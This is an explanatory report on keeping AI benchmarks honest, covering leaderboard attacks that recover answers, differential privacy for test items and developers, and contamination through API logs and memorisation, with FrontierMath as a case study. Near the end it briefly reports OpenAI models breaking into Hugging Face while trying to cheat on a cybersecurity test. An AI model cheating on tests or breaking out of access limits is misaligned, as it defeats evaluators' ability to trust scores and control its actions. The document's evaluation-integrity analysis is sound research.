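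A leaderboard that publishes ranks without scores can still leak the test answers. Zheng describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks, based on each account's best result. The attacker submits a list of yes-or-no answers from one account and the same list with one answer changed from another, then sees which ranks higher. The attacker changes another answer in the better list and submits it from whichever account is behind. If that account moves ahead, the change was right; otherwise it was wrong. Repeating this step recovers every answer in about one submission per question. Rounding scores before ranking them blocks the attack, because submissions that differ by one answer will usually be tied.

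### Several ways to be the best

All of these designs assume that each model has a single score. Evaluators of language models often report several, such as scores on different subjects, and users may care about some more than others. Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that lets a user choose the weight of each of d criteria. The evaluator estimates the best weighted score that any model submitted so far would achieve on new questions. It doesn't have to give an accurate score for every model, so the guarantee directly extends Blum and Hardt's.

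With one score, only a few submissions can beat the record by a clear margin. With several criteria, many more can. Suppose three models have these error rates in two subjects:

| Model | Errors in subject 1 | Errors in subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

If the subjects count equally, B beats A by 40% to 50%. If only subject 2 counts, C beats both by at least 30 points. Each model sets a record under some weighting when it arrives, even though A and C have the same average.

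Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible series of such records the frontier capacity. With a single score and a margin of 5 points, the capacity is 21. If users can compare models on any one of ten subjects but can't combine subjects, it is 201. If they can weight the subjects however they like, it can grow exponentially with the number of subjects.

The number of test items the evaluator needs depends on the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the number of items has to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the number of items has to grow with √k, as it would if the evaluator scored every submission. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

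In the proof, an attacker could get a score for every submission by preparing a series of models, each of which beats all the earlier ones by a clear margin under its own weighting. After submitting each model, the attacker asks for the best score under that model's weighting. The answer is the new model's own score, so reporting only record scores no longer hides anything. The same √k factor applies even if the evaluator names only an approximate winner and gives no scores, because the attacker can submit models in pairs and find a score by repeated comparison, as in a binary search.

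Allouah and Duchi also propose a leaderboard that comes close to these limits, called the Frontier Ladder.

1. The evaluator keeps a list of noisy profiles, each with one result per criterion.
2. When a new model arrives, it finds the weighting under which the model improves most on the list. It has to consider every allowed weighting, because a model that looks poor under today's weighting may be the best under tomorrow's.
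3. It compares that improvement with a threshold, using the sparse vector technique. If the improvement is too small, the list stays as it is.
4. If the improvement is large enough, the evaluator adds Gaussian noise to the model's profile and puts it on the list.
5. It answers each user's request with the best weighted score on the list.

The Frontier Ladder is differentially private, and a fixed limit on the number of new profiles bounds the total ε. The proof uses a very strict total, about 0.0008 for a target error of 10 points. With five criteria, 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the test set would need more than 150 million items for the noise to be small enough for the proof. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether simpler methods could work with realistic test sets.

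### False winners on four benchmarks

To test whether several criteria cause trouble on real tests, they attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked two real models with different strengths. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each question to one of the two models. The earlier routers followed random rules, and the last one sent each question to the model that most of the useful earlier routers had chosen. They repeated this 250 times per benchmark, each time randomly splitting the questions into a set that the attacker got feedback on and a set for checking the result.

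The trials compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard published a router's average only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's results on every criterion, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In the table, a false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the reused items but not on the others. The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the other items. The table shows the gap that one trial in ten exceeded.

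| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, single score | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
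| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The contrast on HELM Lite comes from how much the leaderboard published. Under Pareto feedback, it revealed the results of almost 13,000 random routers per trial. With a single score, it revealed the results of fewer than one router per 100 trials, so the attacker had almost no results to use. None of the final routers came first on the items held back for checking.

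Requiring a minimum margin of improvement helped, as it does in the Ladder. On HELM Capabilities, when the leaderboard published only improvements of more than half a point under some weighting, the share of false winners fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced this share further but also withheld real improvements, which eventually made the published scores less accurate.

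These were deliberate attacks that used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Some leaderboards also had few real models to beat, with seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 14 on HELM Lite. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their experiments also don't test noise as a defence, because every published result was exact and they didn't run the Frontier Ladder on the benchmarks.

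An evaluator can reduce the risk of false winners by limiting the comparisons it supports. If it posts only the best result on each subject, not each model's full profile, the proven lower limit on the number of items reaches √k only when there are about as many subjects as submissions. However, users who need a model that is good at several subjects at once can't identify it from such a leaderboard.

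## Can developers' submissions be hidden from one another as well?

Leaderboards such as the Shaky Ladder add noise to protect test items, but that noise does little to hide one developer's results from another. Joint differential privacy is better suited to hiding them. If the developers are the participants and their models are the inputs, it requires that changing one developer's model have very little effect on the reports that all the others receive.

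A public table of scores breaks this rule. Suppose developer A replaces a model that answers all 1,000 items correctly with one that answers none. Every other developer can see A's entry fall from 100% to 0%. If the scores are exact, the table can't satisfy the rule at any finite ε unless δ is 1. Noise that protects single items at ε = 1 has a scale of 0.1 percentage points, a thousandth of the change in A's score, so it protects A's model only at ε = 1,000. To lower that ε to 1, the evaluator would have to add noise with a scale of 100 percentage points to every entry.

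Publishing only the best score doesn't help, because one developer's model can raise it by up to 100 points however many others take part.

The conflict matters for unreleased versions of a model, because a competitor could learn from a table of scores how far along those versions are. A developer that has already released its model may be happy to see its score in the table.

### A private report and a noisy average

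The guarantee lets the evaluator send each developer a private report on its own model. That report still needs noise to protect the test items, but it needs no noise to protect the other developers, because it doesn't depend on their models.

The evaluator can also post a noisy average over all developers, so that each can see roughly how it compares. With five developers, replacing one model changes the average by at most 20 points. With fifty, it changes by at most 2 points. If the evaluator counts any score below 60% as 60% and any score above 90% as 90%, the change is at most 30 points divided by the number of developers. The evaluator has to choose these limits without looking at the submissions.

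| Developers | Scores counted | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Noise stays within this range 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–100% | 20 points | 60 points |
| 5 | 60–90% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 0–100% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 60–90% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

With five developers, the average is too noisy to be of much use. With fifty, it can be quite informative.

Leaving the noise out would be risky because developers could combine their scores to work out someone else's. Suppose five developers learn that their exact average score is 70%, so their scores add up to 350. Four of them compare their scores of 65, 66, 70 and 71, which add up to 272, and work out that the fifth scored 78%. If the average had noise of 20 points, their estimate of the fifth score would have noise of 100 points, because they multiply the average by five.

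The average uses very little of the test set's privacy budget. Replacing one item changes the average by at most 0.1 points, so noise with a scale of 20 points protects each item at ε = 0.005. The developers' budget runs down much faster. If the evaluator posts a new average every quarter at ε = 1, a developer that takes part all year has a total ε of 4.

### Keeping questions secret

Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) studied a similar problem with databases in *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*. People who query a database may want to hide their queries from competitors, or from the suspects in a police investigation. A developer who submits a model to a private test is also querying hidden data, to find out what share of the items the model answers correctly.

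The simplest way to hide the questions is to answer each one with fresh noise and ignore all the others. Developer B's reports then don't depend on A's submissions, so B learns nothing about them, even if B compares reports with everyone else. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan call such a procedure stateless, because it keeps no memory of other questions. They prove that a stateless procedure can't give even roughly accurate answers to more than about n² questions while protecting n records.

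Their proof describes an attack. For a test with 1,000 items, the attacker would be someone who knows 999 of them and is trying to learn the last.

1. The attacker picks a random number of the known items, and makes every submission answer exactly those correctly and the other known items wrongly.
2. For every other question that might be the missing item, it tosses a coin in each submission to decide whether the model answers it correctly.
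3. It checks which of these questions tended to go with higher scores.

Getting the missing item right raises the true score by 1/n. The evaluator's noise can hide this in any one report, but random variation in an average over t reports is only about 1/√t, so the effect becomes detectable when t is around n². The attack finds the missing item only about once in n² attempts, but that is far more often than guessing among a huge number of possible questions would, and more often than differential privacy allows.

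On a test of 1,000 items, the noise becomes a problem well before n² submissions. At a total ε of 1 with δ at 10⁻⁶, Gaussian noise reaches a standard deviation of 10 points at about 350 submissions and 100 points at about 35,000. An evaluator that expects fewer than 100 submissions can use independent noise and hide the developers' models from one another without any further loss of accuracy.

Procedures that coordinate their answers can handle exponentially many questions because they use the connections between the questions. However, one person's answers then depend on what others have asked. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan give the example of a public summary that answers a batch of questions accurately. Any such summary must be wrong about some other questions, so a question it answers badly was probably not in the batch.

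They get around this with two layers. The inner layer answers everyone's questions and protects the data, with an error of about n^(−1/2). Each analyst also gets a separate outer layer, which receives only the inner layer's answers and hides the small differences in them that depend on other people's questions. The outer layer raises the error to about n^(−1/4). This design protects an analyst's questions from one curious analyst, but not from several who compare answers.

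### A game between two players

*Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) gives a method that protects both the data and the analysts' questions, even if analysts collude. It defines privacy for the questions using the same inequality as joint differential privacy, with each analyst's questions as the input.

Their method builds an artificial dataset by simulating a game. When the method is applied to a test, a data player picks possible test items and a query player picks submitted models. Let q(x) be 1 if model q answers item x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let q(D) be the model's score on the real test set D. The query player bets either that the artificial test overstates q's score, for a payoff of q(x) − q(D), or that it understates the score, for a payoff of q(D) − q(x). The data player tries to keep these payoffs low.

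The data player can keep the average payoff at zero by drawing items at random from the real test set, so in an equilibrium the artificial test must give every model the right score. The procedure looks for an approximate equilibrium.

1. Both players start with equal weight on all their options.
2. In each round, each player draws an option at random according to the weights.
3. Each player then lowers the weights of options that would have done badly against the other's choice.
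4. After many rounds, the items that the data player drew become the artificial test, which everyone receives.
5. The procedure finds the models that the artificial test scores badly, and privately sends their developers noisy versions of the real scores.

Changing one real item changes each payoff by at most 1/n, so it has little effect on the random draws. The procedure limits the influence of any single model by capping the weight the query player can put on it. Because of this cap, the artificial test can be wrong about some of the submitted models, so the last step is necessary, and a bad answer no longer shows that nobody asked the question.

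This version hides one question at a time. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model and the evaluator protects each at ε = 0.1, the series as a whole is protected only at ε = 2. In a stronger version, the query player picks analysts (here, developers) instead of questions and looks for any analyst with at least one bad answer, so changing all of one developer's submissions changes only one of the query player's options. This raises the error from about n^(−1/2) to about n^(−1/3).

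Both versions need all the questions at once. Hsu, Roth and Ullman also describe an online method, which answers questions as they arrive and protects each question individually. It keeps an estimate of the data and answers from a random sample of that estimate whenever the answer is close enough. It saves the questions for which the estimate is too far off and uses them to correct the estimate in batches of random size, so that one question has little influence on the content or timing of an update. For questions about shares, such as accuracy, the error is about n^(−2/5). For more general statistics with a sensitivity of 1/n, it is about n^(−1/10).

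The table compares the errors for questions about shares, in percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | What it hides | Withstands collusion | Allows adaptive questions | Error with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Everyone else's questions | No | Yes | 18 |
| Game, batch | One question | Yes | No | 3.2 |
| Game, batch | All of one analyst's questions | Yes | No | 10 |
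| Online | One question | Yes | No | 6.3 |

None of these methods covers developers who both compare reports and choose new submissions in the light of old ones. Independent noise covers both.

The constants also make the methods unsuitable for ordinary tests. With 1,000 items, the settings for the first batch method let the artificial test be wrong about more than 12,000 questions. In the version that protects whole analysts, the artificial test can be wrong for more than 1,200 analysts. So an evaluator with five developers and 100 submissions would get no accuracy guarantee from the artificial test. The online method answers from its guess unless the apparent error exceeds a threshold. At ε = 1, the paper's settings put that threshold above 100 points unless there are more than 1.8 trillion items. Hsu, Roth and Ullman say they did not try to find the best constants.

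### Free-text items

A more basic obstacle is that the data player needs a list of every possible record, and the running time grows in proportion to the length of that list. This is manageable for a database with 20 yes-or-no attributes, which allows about a million records. But a question of 300 characters, with 32 possible characters in each place, could be any of about 10^451 texts. The procedure would need the correct answer to every one of them, as well as each submitted model's answer.

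An evaluator could shorten the list by drawing its items from a known pool of, say, 10,000 old examination questions. It would then have to run every model on all 10,000 questions to score each model on 1,000 of them. Developers could also train on the pool.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the obstacle for test items in general. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan report a later proof by Jonathan Ullman that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient differentially private procedure, even one with memory, can answer many more than n² arbitrary questions about data from a very large universe of possible records. Coordination therefore loses most of its theoretical advantage over independent noise in the case closest to language-model tests.

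### Separate or shared leaderboards

An evaluator can give each developer a separate private leaderboard with its own noise. Activity on one board then doesn't affect any other, so each developer's models are perfectly hidden from the other developers. But all the boards use the same test items, and developers who compare their scores learn more about those items than any of them would alone.

Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, show that if each analyst has a separate privacy loss, the loss when they all collude lies between the largest single ε and the sum of the εs. For five developers with an ε of 1 each, that is between 1 and 5. With independent Gaussian noise and δ at 10⁻⁶, the formula for adding up losses gives about 2.3.

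The evaluator can plan for collusion by setting a single privacy budget for all the developers. For five developers with 20 submissions each to a 1,000-item test, a total ε of 1 requires 5.35 points of Gaussian noise per score, the same amount as for any 100 reports. If the evaluator trusts the developers not to share scores, 2.4 points are enough.

*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a working system that gives each analyst a separate budget and blocks further queries when that budget runs out. The system relies on analysts not colluding. The paper mentions that analysts at the same company could share a budget instead. For AI testing, that would mean one budget per developer, however many of its teams submit models.

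If the evaluator uses a single budget for all developers, it should divide it into fixed quotas in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose submission is refused learns that the others have made many submissions.

Zhang and He show how to reach the lower limit when several analysts want the same statistic. The system adds noise to the statistic once, gives the result to the most trusted analyst, and adds more noise to that result for each of the others. Because the other versions are made from the first result, comparing them all reveals no more about the data than the first result does. An evaluator could use this method to report the score of a public baseline model to all five developers. It doesn't help with the developers' own models, because each needs a different score.

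Answering people's questions together can also save privacy budget, but some people may get less accurate answers than they would with their own share. *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a total ε of 1. Alice and Bob want the number of deaths in each of 11 age groups, and Carol wants only the total. If each gets a third of the budget, the expected squared error is 198 each for Alice and Bob and 18 for Carol. If the system answers the questions together, the error is 22 for all three, so Carol would do better with her own third.

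Pujol and colleagues developed methods that never make an analyst worse off for joining and can reduce the error by a factor of up to √k for k analysts. They also want to keep new analysts from increasing the error for existing ones, which some pooled methods fail to do. Among competing developers, such an increase would be unfair and would also compromise privacy, because a developer whose error bars widen can infer that someone else has asked for something different. Answering each developer separately avoids this because each one's error stays the same whatever the others ask.

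A shared Ladder saves budget in another way, by reporting only new records. Suppose the record is 70% and A submits a model that scores 80%. If B then submits one that scores 75%, the posted score doesn't change. Without A's submission, it would have risen to 75%, so B learns that a competitor has a better model.

A shared board can still keep ε considerably lower. If five developers each set ten records on separate Shaky Ladders, that makes 50 records, while a shared board might have only ten. Since ε grows with the square root of the number of records, it would be about 2.2 times as large with separate boards if everyone colluded. That increase is probably worth accepting when developers submit unreleased models, but a shared board makes more sense if all the models are public.

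### False accounts

Enforcing a budget for each developer requires knowing who the developers are. In 2015, ImageNet's organizers reported that a team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions to the test server in under six months. The limit was two a week, or about 48 over that period. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days.

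The organisers warned that testing so many similar models could give a team a small but potentially significant advantage. They asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper.

If each account has its own budget of ε = 1, a developer with 30 accounts can get reports with a total ε of up to 30 for the test items. The extra accounts do much less to expose other developers' secrets, as long as the evaluator uses a joint guarantee. Suppose a noisy average covers 50 accounts, of which B controls 49 and A has one. B can subtract its own 49 scores from the total, but noise with a scale of 2 points on the average becomes noise with a scale of 100 points on A's score. A still has its full protection at ε = 1, although B can make the average meaningless.

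The two-layer method fails in this situation because it protects only against a single account. A developer with several accounts also weakens its own protection, since the guarantee covers one participant's input at a time. If the developer spreads its submissions over 30 accounts, the ε for all of them together is 30 times as large.

### Publishing one's own score

Developers often want to advertise a good result. A developer can publish its score without weakening anyone else's protection, because each developer's guarantee already assumes that all the others may compare their reports. The evaluator can therefore offer a public table that developers can choose to join.

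Publishing scores does affect the privacy of the test items. Any developer or outsider can combine a public score with whatever else they know, so a separate budget for each developer no longer bounds what that developer can learn. The evaluator has to count all published scores towards every developer's total.

A voluntary table can also reveal something about the developers who stay out of it. If four of five developers publish scores above 80%, readers may suspect that the fifth did worse. No amount of noise prevents this, because the clue comes from the fifth developer's decision not to publish. The evaluator can weaken the clue by asking developers to decide whether to publish before they see their scores. That would also stop a developer from testing 20 versions and publishing only the luckiest result.

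## What happens once a developer's servers have seen the questions?

Noise, private reports and leaderboard rules all control what an evaluator publishes. They don't prevent exposure, which happens when a test item's text reaches a developer's machines. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there as a prompt, and adding noise to the score afterwards can't hide those questions from the developer.

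If a developer's servers receive every test question, differential privacy no longer protects the questions from that developer. The developer receives the prompts as well as the report, so both count as output. If one test item is replaced, the original question arrives as a prompt with probability 1 under the original test set and 0 under the changed one. The definition of differential privacy therefore requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which no finite ε satisfies unless δ is 1. Sending fewer items lowers the minimum δ only in proportion. If the evaluator sends a random 50 of its 500 items, δ must still be at least 0.1, and a useful δ is far below 1/500.

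If an evaluator advertises ε = 1, that figure therefore applies only to people who see the report and nothing else. If five developers' servers have all received the questions, it doesn't apply to any of those developers.

Exposure also breaks the joint guarantee for a pooled test. When the evaluator tests developer B's model through B's API, it sends B the 200 items that developer A contributed, word for word. The billboard lemma then doesn't apply, because it requires B's result to depend only on the public message and B's own input.

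The answer key is better protected than the questions, because the evaluator doesn't send it to the developer. Noise in the report still limits what the scores reveal about any one answer, beyond what the developer can work out from the question. This protection is useful if the questions are too hard for the developer to solve.

### From a prompt to a higher score

Exposure also removes the protection against overfitting. The proof for the Shaky Ladder covers any analyst who, in Hardt's words, "does not otherwise have access to the sample". The transfer theorem behind it requires that a test item influence the developer's next model only through the noisy report. A developer that has the prompts can train on them, so replacing one question could greatly change the next model, however noisy the report is.

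The first test of a model is still fair, since a model whose training ended before the prompts arrived can't have learned from them. The problem arises when the evaluator uses the same items again:

1. The API logs the question and the model's answer.
2. The developer stores the log, perhaps to fix faults or look for misuse.
3. An employee or an automatic filter selects the question as useful training material.
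4. The developer adds it to the training data for the next model.
5. The next model memorises the item.
6. The evaluator tests that model on the same items, and the score goes up.

The score rises only if every step happens, so a developer can prevent the problem by deleting the log. But the problem can occur without anyone cheating. Truong and colleagues explain that *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* is partly about how this differs from school examinations, because people forget most questions, while a company can store them with each API call. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives advice to benchmark makers, says contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

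One test can also leave many copies of a question in the logs. A model that works in several steps usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, including the original question. Evaluators may also repeat a test. Removing duplicates from the training data would limit the effect of these copies.

Test questions can be easy to find in a developer's server logs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* publishes the instructions that come before every problem in its mathematics test. This lets outsiders check the method, but a developer could find all the problems by searching its logs for those instructions.

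### Promises about stored prompts

An evaluator can ask a developer not to keep the test prompts or train on them. Data terms differ between companies, and may also differ between a company's API and its consumer app. The evaluator needs to know whether prompts can enter training data, how long the company stores them, who can read them and what exceptions apply.

The exceptions matter most for safety tests. Companies often reserve the right to examine prompts that suggest misuse, and questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons are likely to trigger a review. A court can also order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete.

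A promise not to train on prompts blocks step 4, but employees may still read the questions. A promise not to store prompts protects more because it blocks step 2. Neither promise has an ε, because both depend on what the developer does with the text it receives, which an outside evaluator can rarely check. Differential privacy's limit holds whatever the recipient does with the report, so it doesn't depend on trusting the recipient.

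If a developer has released its model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on another company's servers. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by Fireworks, a hosting company, "for data security". On public tests, the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own API. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested the model on only a random sample of 100 problems from FrontierMath's main set, which made the score less precise. The hosting company also receives the questions, though it has less reason to train on them if it doesn't develop models.

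### What a developer can do without the answer key

A log contains the model's own answers, some of them wrong, so training on raw logs may not teach a model the correct answers. The developer first has to get the questions answered by paid experts or a stronger model.

Training on test questions can raise a model's score even when the answers come from another model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained two small open models to reason step by step, using worked answers from a more advanced model. In one version, the training examples included half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then averaged 47.2% on the tests, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.4 points.

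A developer can also train on questions similar to the ones it has seen. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became much better at problems of this type, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. That is a real skill, but a test made up of such problems would overstate how good the model is at mathematics in general, even if the questions were reworded.

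### How much memorised items raise a score

Suppose a model would truly answer a share p of the items correctly, and it has memorised the answers to a random share f of them. It gets all the memorised items right and a share p of the rest, so its score is

f + (1 − f)p = p + f(1 − p).

A model with a true score of 50% that has memorised 30% of the items will therefore score 65%. The table shows other cases.

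| True score | 10% memorised | 30% memorised | 50% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% | 90% |

Weak models gain the most from memorisation because they have more wrong answers to correct. Memorisation can also reverse a ranking. The 50% model with 30% of the items memorised will beat a model that scores 60% without memorising any.

The formula assumes that the memorised items are typical of the test. The model's score stays at 50% if it would have answered all of them correctly anyway, and rises to 80% if it would have got them all wrong. The second case is plausible for a developer that searches its logs for questions its model failed and trains on those.

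Adding noise to the report doesn't remove the inflation, because the noise averages zero and the average reported score is still 65%. On 1,000 items at ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 15 points of inflation. More noise would make the inflation harder to see without reducing it. An evaluator that knew f could recover the true score as (0.65 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.5, but it usually doesn't.

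### How many copies it takes

Researchers measure memorisation by planting test items in a model's training data and comparing its accuracy on those with its accuracy on similar items they held back. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this with questions from seven benchmarks. They trained models from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The table shows accuracy by the number of times each question appeared in the training data.

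| Model size | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

With four copies, the larger model did as well as if it had memorised about a third of the questions it had seen.

Longer training weakens the effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about seven times the standard amount of data. Four copies raised its accuracy by only 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

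Larger models need fewer copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and planted between one and 256 copies of each item in the training data. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. Memorisation was weaker when they planted the same items in 500 billion tokens.

Timing also matters. When Wei and colleagues planted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Items planted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than items spread throughout. This is a problem for evaluators because developers often finish training with a small set of carefully chosen examples, which could include a hard question from a recent log.

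Answers that a model has to write out in full are harder to memorise than multiple-choice answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in training data. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies it jumped close to its maximum. Models were more likely to make mistakes when reproducing longer solutions.

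These results don't transfer directly to a test run through an API. The planted items included correct answers, which prompts lack. The models were also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, with at most 344 million parameters in the MATH experiment. Leading models should memorise more from each copy because they are larger, but they train on far more data, which dilutes each copy. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

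### What happened with FrontierMath

OpenAI received most of FrontierMath's problems under a contract, so the test shows what an evaluator can still learn after large-scale exposure. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI ran the test that set o3's record itself, without involving Epoch AI.

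Epoch AI's main safeguard was the holdout of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get only the statements. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own these statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He is right about the questions, but holding back the solutions still helps when a problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

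OpenAI's access to the problems later varied by difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld both the problems and solutions for the other 20. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models on the shared and withheld Tier 4 problems. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro results came from *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

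| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did better on the same 20 held-out problems, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But those problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could hide some inflation. Epoch AI could check this by testing models from developers that had access to neither the held-out problems nor the others. If those models show the same gap, the difference in difficulty explains it.

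The Tiers 1–3 comparison is too imprecise to show whether scores were inflated. The 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with anything from no inflation to about 25 points. If memorisation caused the whole gap, f would be about 17% under the formula.

Testing also exposes held-out problems. Because of trouble with the API, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent all 48 private Tier 4 problems to OpenAI's servers, including the 20 withheld from the company under the contract. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu called the holdout "unseen-by-OpenAI", but after such a test that can mean only that OpenAI's staff haven't looked at the problems.

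OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. Leaked solutions can't account for much of that. Under the earlier split, if the model had memorised all 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, f is 0.58 and the formula still gives a true score of about 95%. With scores this high, comparing the two groups no longer reveals much about memorisation.

### Models that search the web

A model with a search tool can expose questions to more companies. If it copies a sentence from a private question into a search engine, the search company receives that sentence, even though it has no agreement with the evaluator. This risk exists for private tests. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compared several systems, the models could search the web while working on the problems. Epoch AI considers allowing web search valid because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look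 up papers too.

A model that searches the web during a test can also find answers there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At the next, the model finds background about the question that narrows down the answer. At the highest, it finds a page with both the question and the correct answer, which it can copy.

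Keeping a question secret rules out the highest level as long as nobody posts it, but parts of its solution may already be online. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a particular Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

An evaluator can prevent both kinds of leak by cutting off internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a planned test of 68 open problems in which models get tools such as computer algebra and an offline collection of mathematics papers. The restriction has to be secure, since models may look for ways around it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

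The problems in FrontierMath Erdos are public, so models will eventually train on their solutions. Epoch AI can correct for this by leaving out any problem that someone had solved before a model's training data ended. An evaluator with a private test set could similarly record when it first sent each item to each developer, and treat that item as exposed for all of that developer's later models.

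### Detecting memorisation

The most direct check for memorisation is to compare scores on old items with scores on new ones from the same source. Suppose a model scores 65% on 500 old items and 50% on 500 new ones. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so the 15-point gap is clear evidence of memorisation if the two sets are equally hard. Small amounts of memorisation are much harder to detect. If the model has memorised 10% of the old items, the expected gap is 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator would need about 1,600 items of each kind. The new items also lose their value for later checks once the evaluator has sent them to the developer.

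Changing the old items is cheaper than writing new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems in one experiment and changed the numbers in another. On the changed problems, even models that had trained on hundreds of copies of the originals did no better than models that had trained on none. But testing with changed items mainly detects word-for-word memorisation, and could miss a developer that has trained its model on many variants of each question or taught it the method.

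The evaluator can also put a marker, a unique string of characters, into the prompts. It can generate 100 random strings, use one and keep the other 99 secret. Later, it measures how predictable each string is to a new model. If the model never trained on the prompts, the real marker has a 1% chance of ranking first. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that models memorise strings of rare tokens most easily, and that going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured leakage.

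A marker also lets an honest developer find the test items and remove them from its training data, but a dishonest developer can delete the marker and keep the questions. A model that shows no trace of the marker may therefore still have been trained on the questions. Checking a model for the marker also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to text, which not every API provides.

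Bordt and Pawelczyk also tried a hidden marker by adding faint noise to the numerical form of some training text. At a 1% false alarm rate, their test detected this text more often than chance would. An outside evaluator sends ordinary text and has no access to the training process, so it can't use this method without the developer's help.

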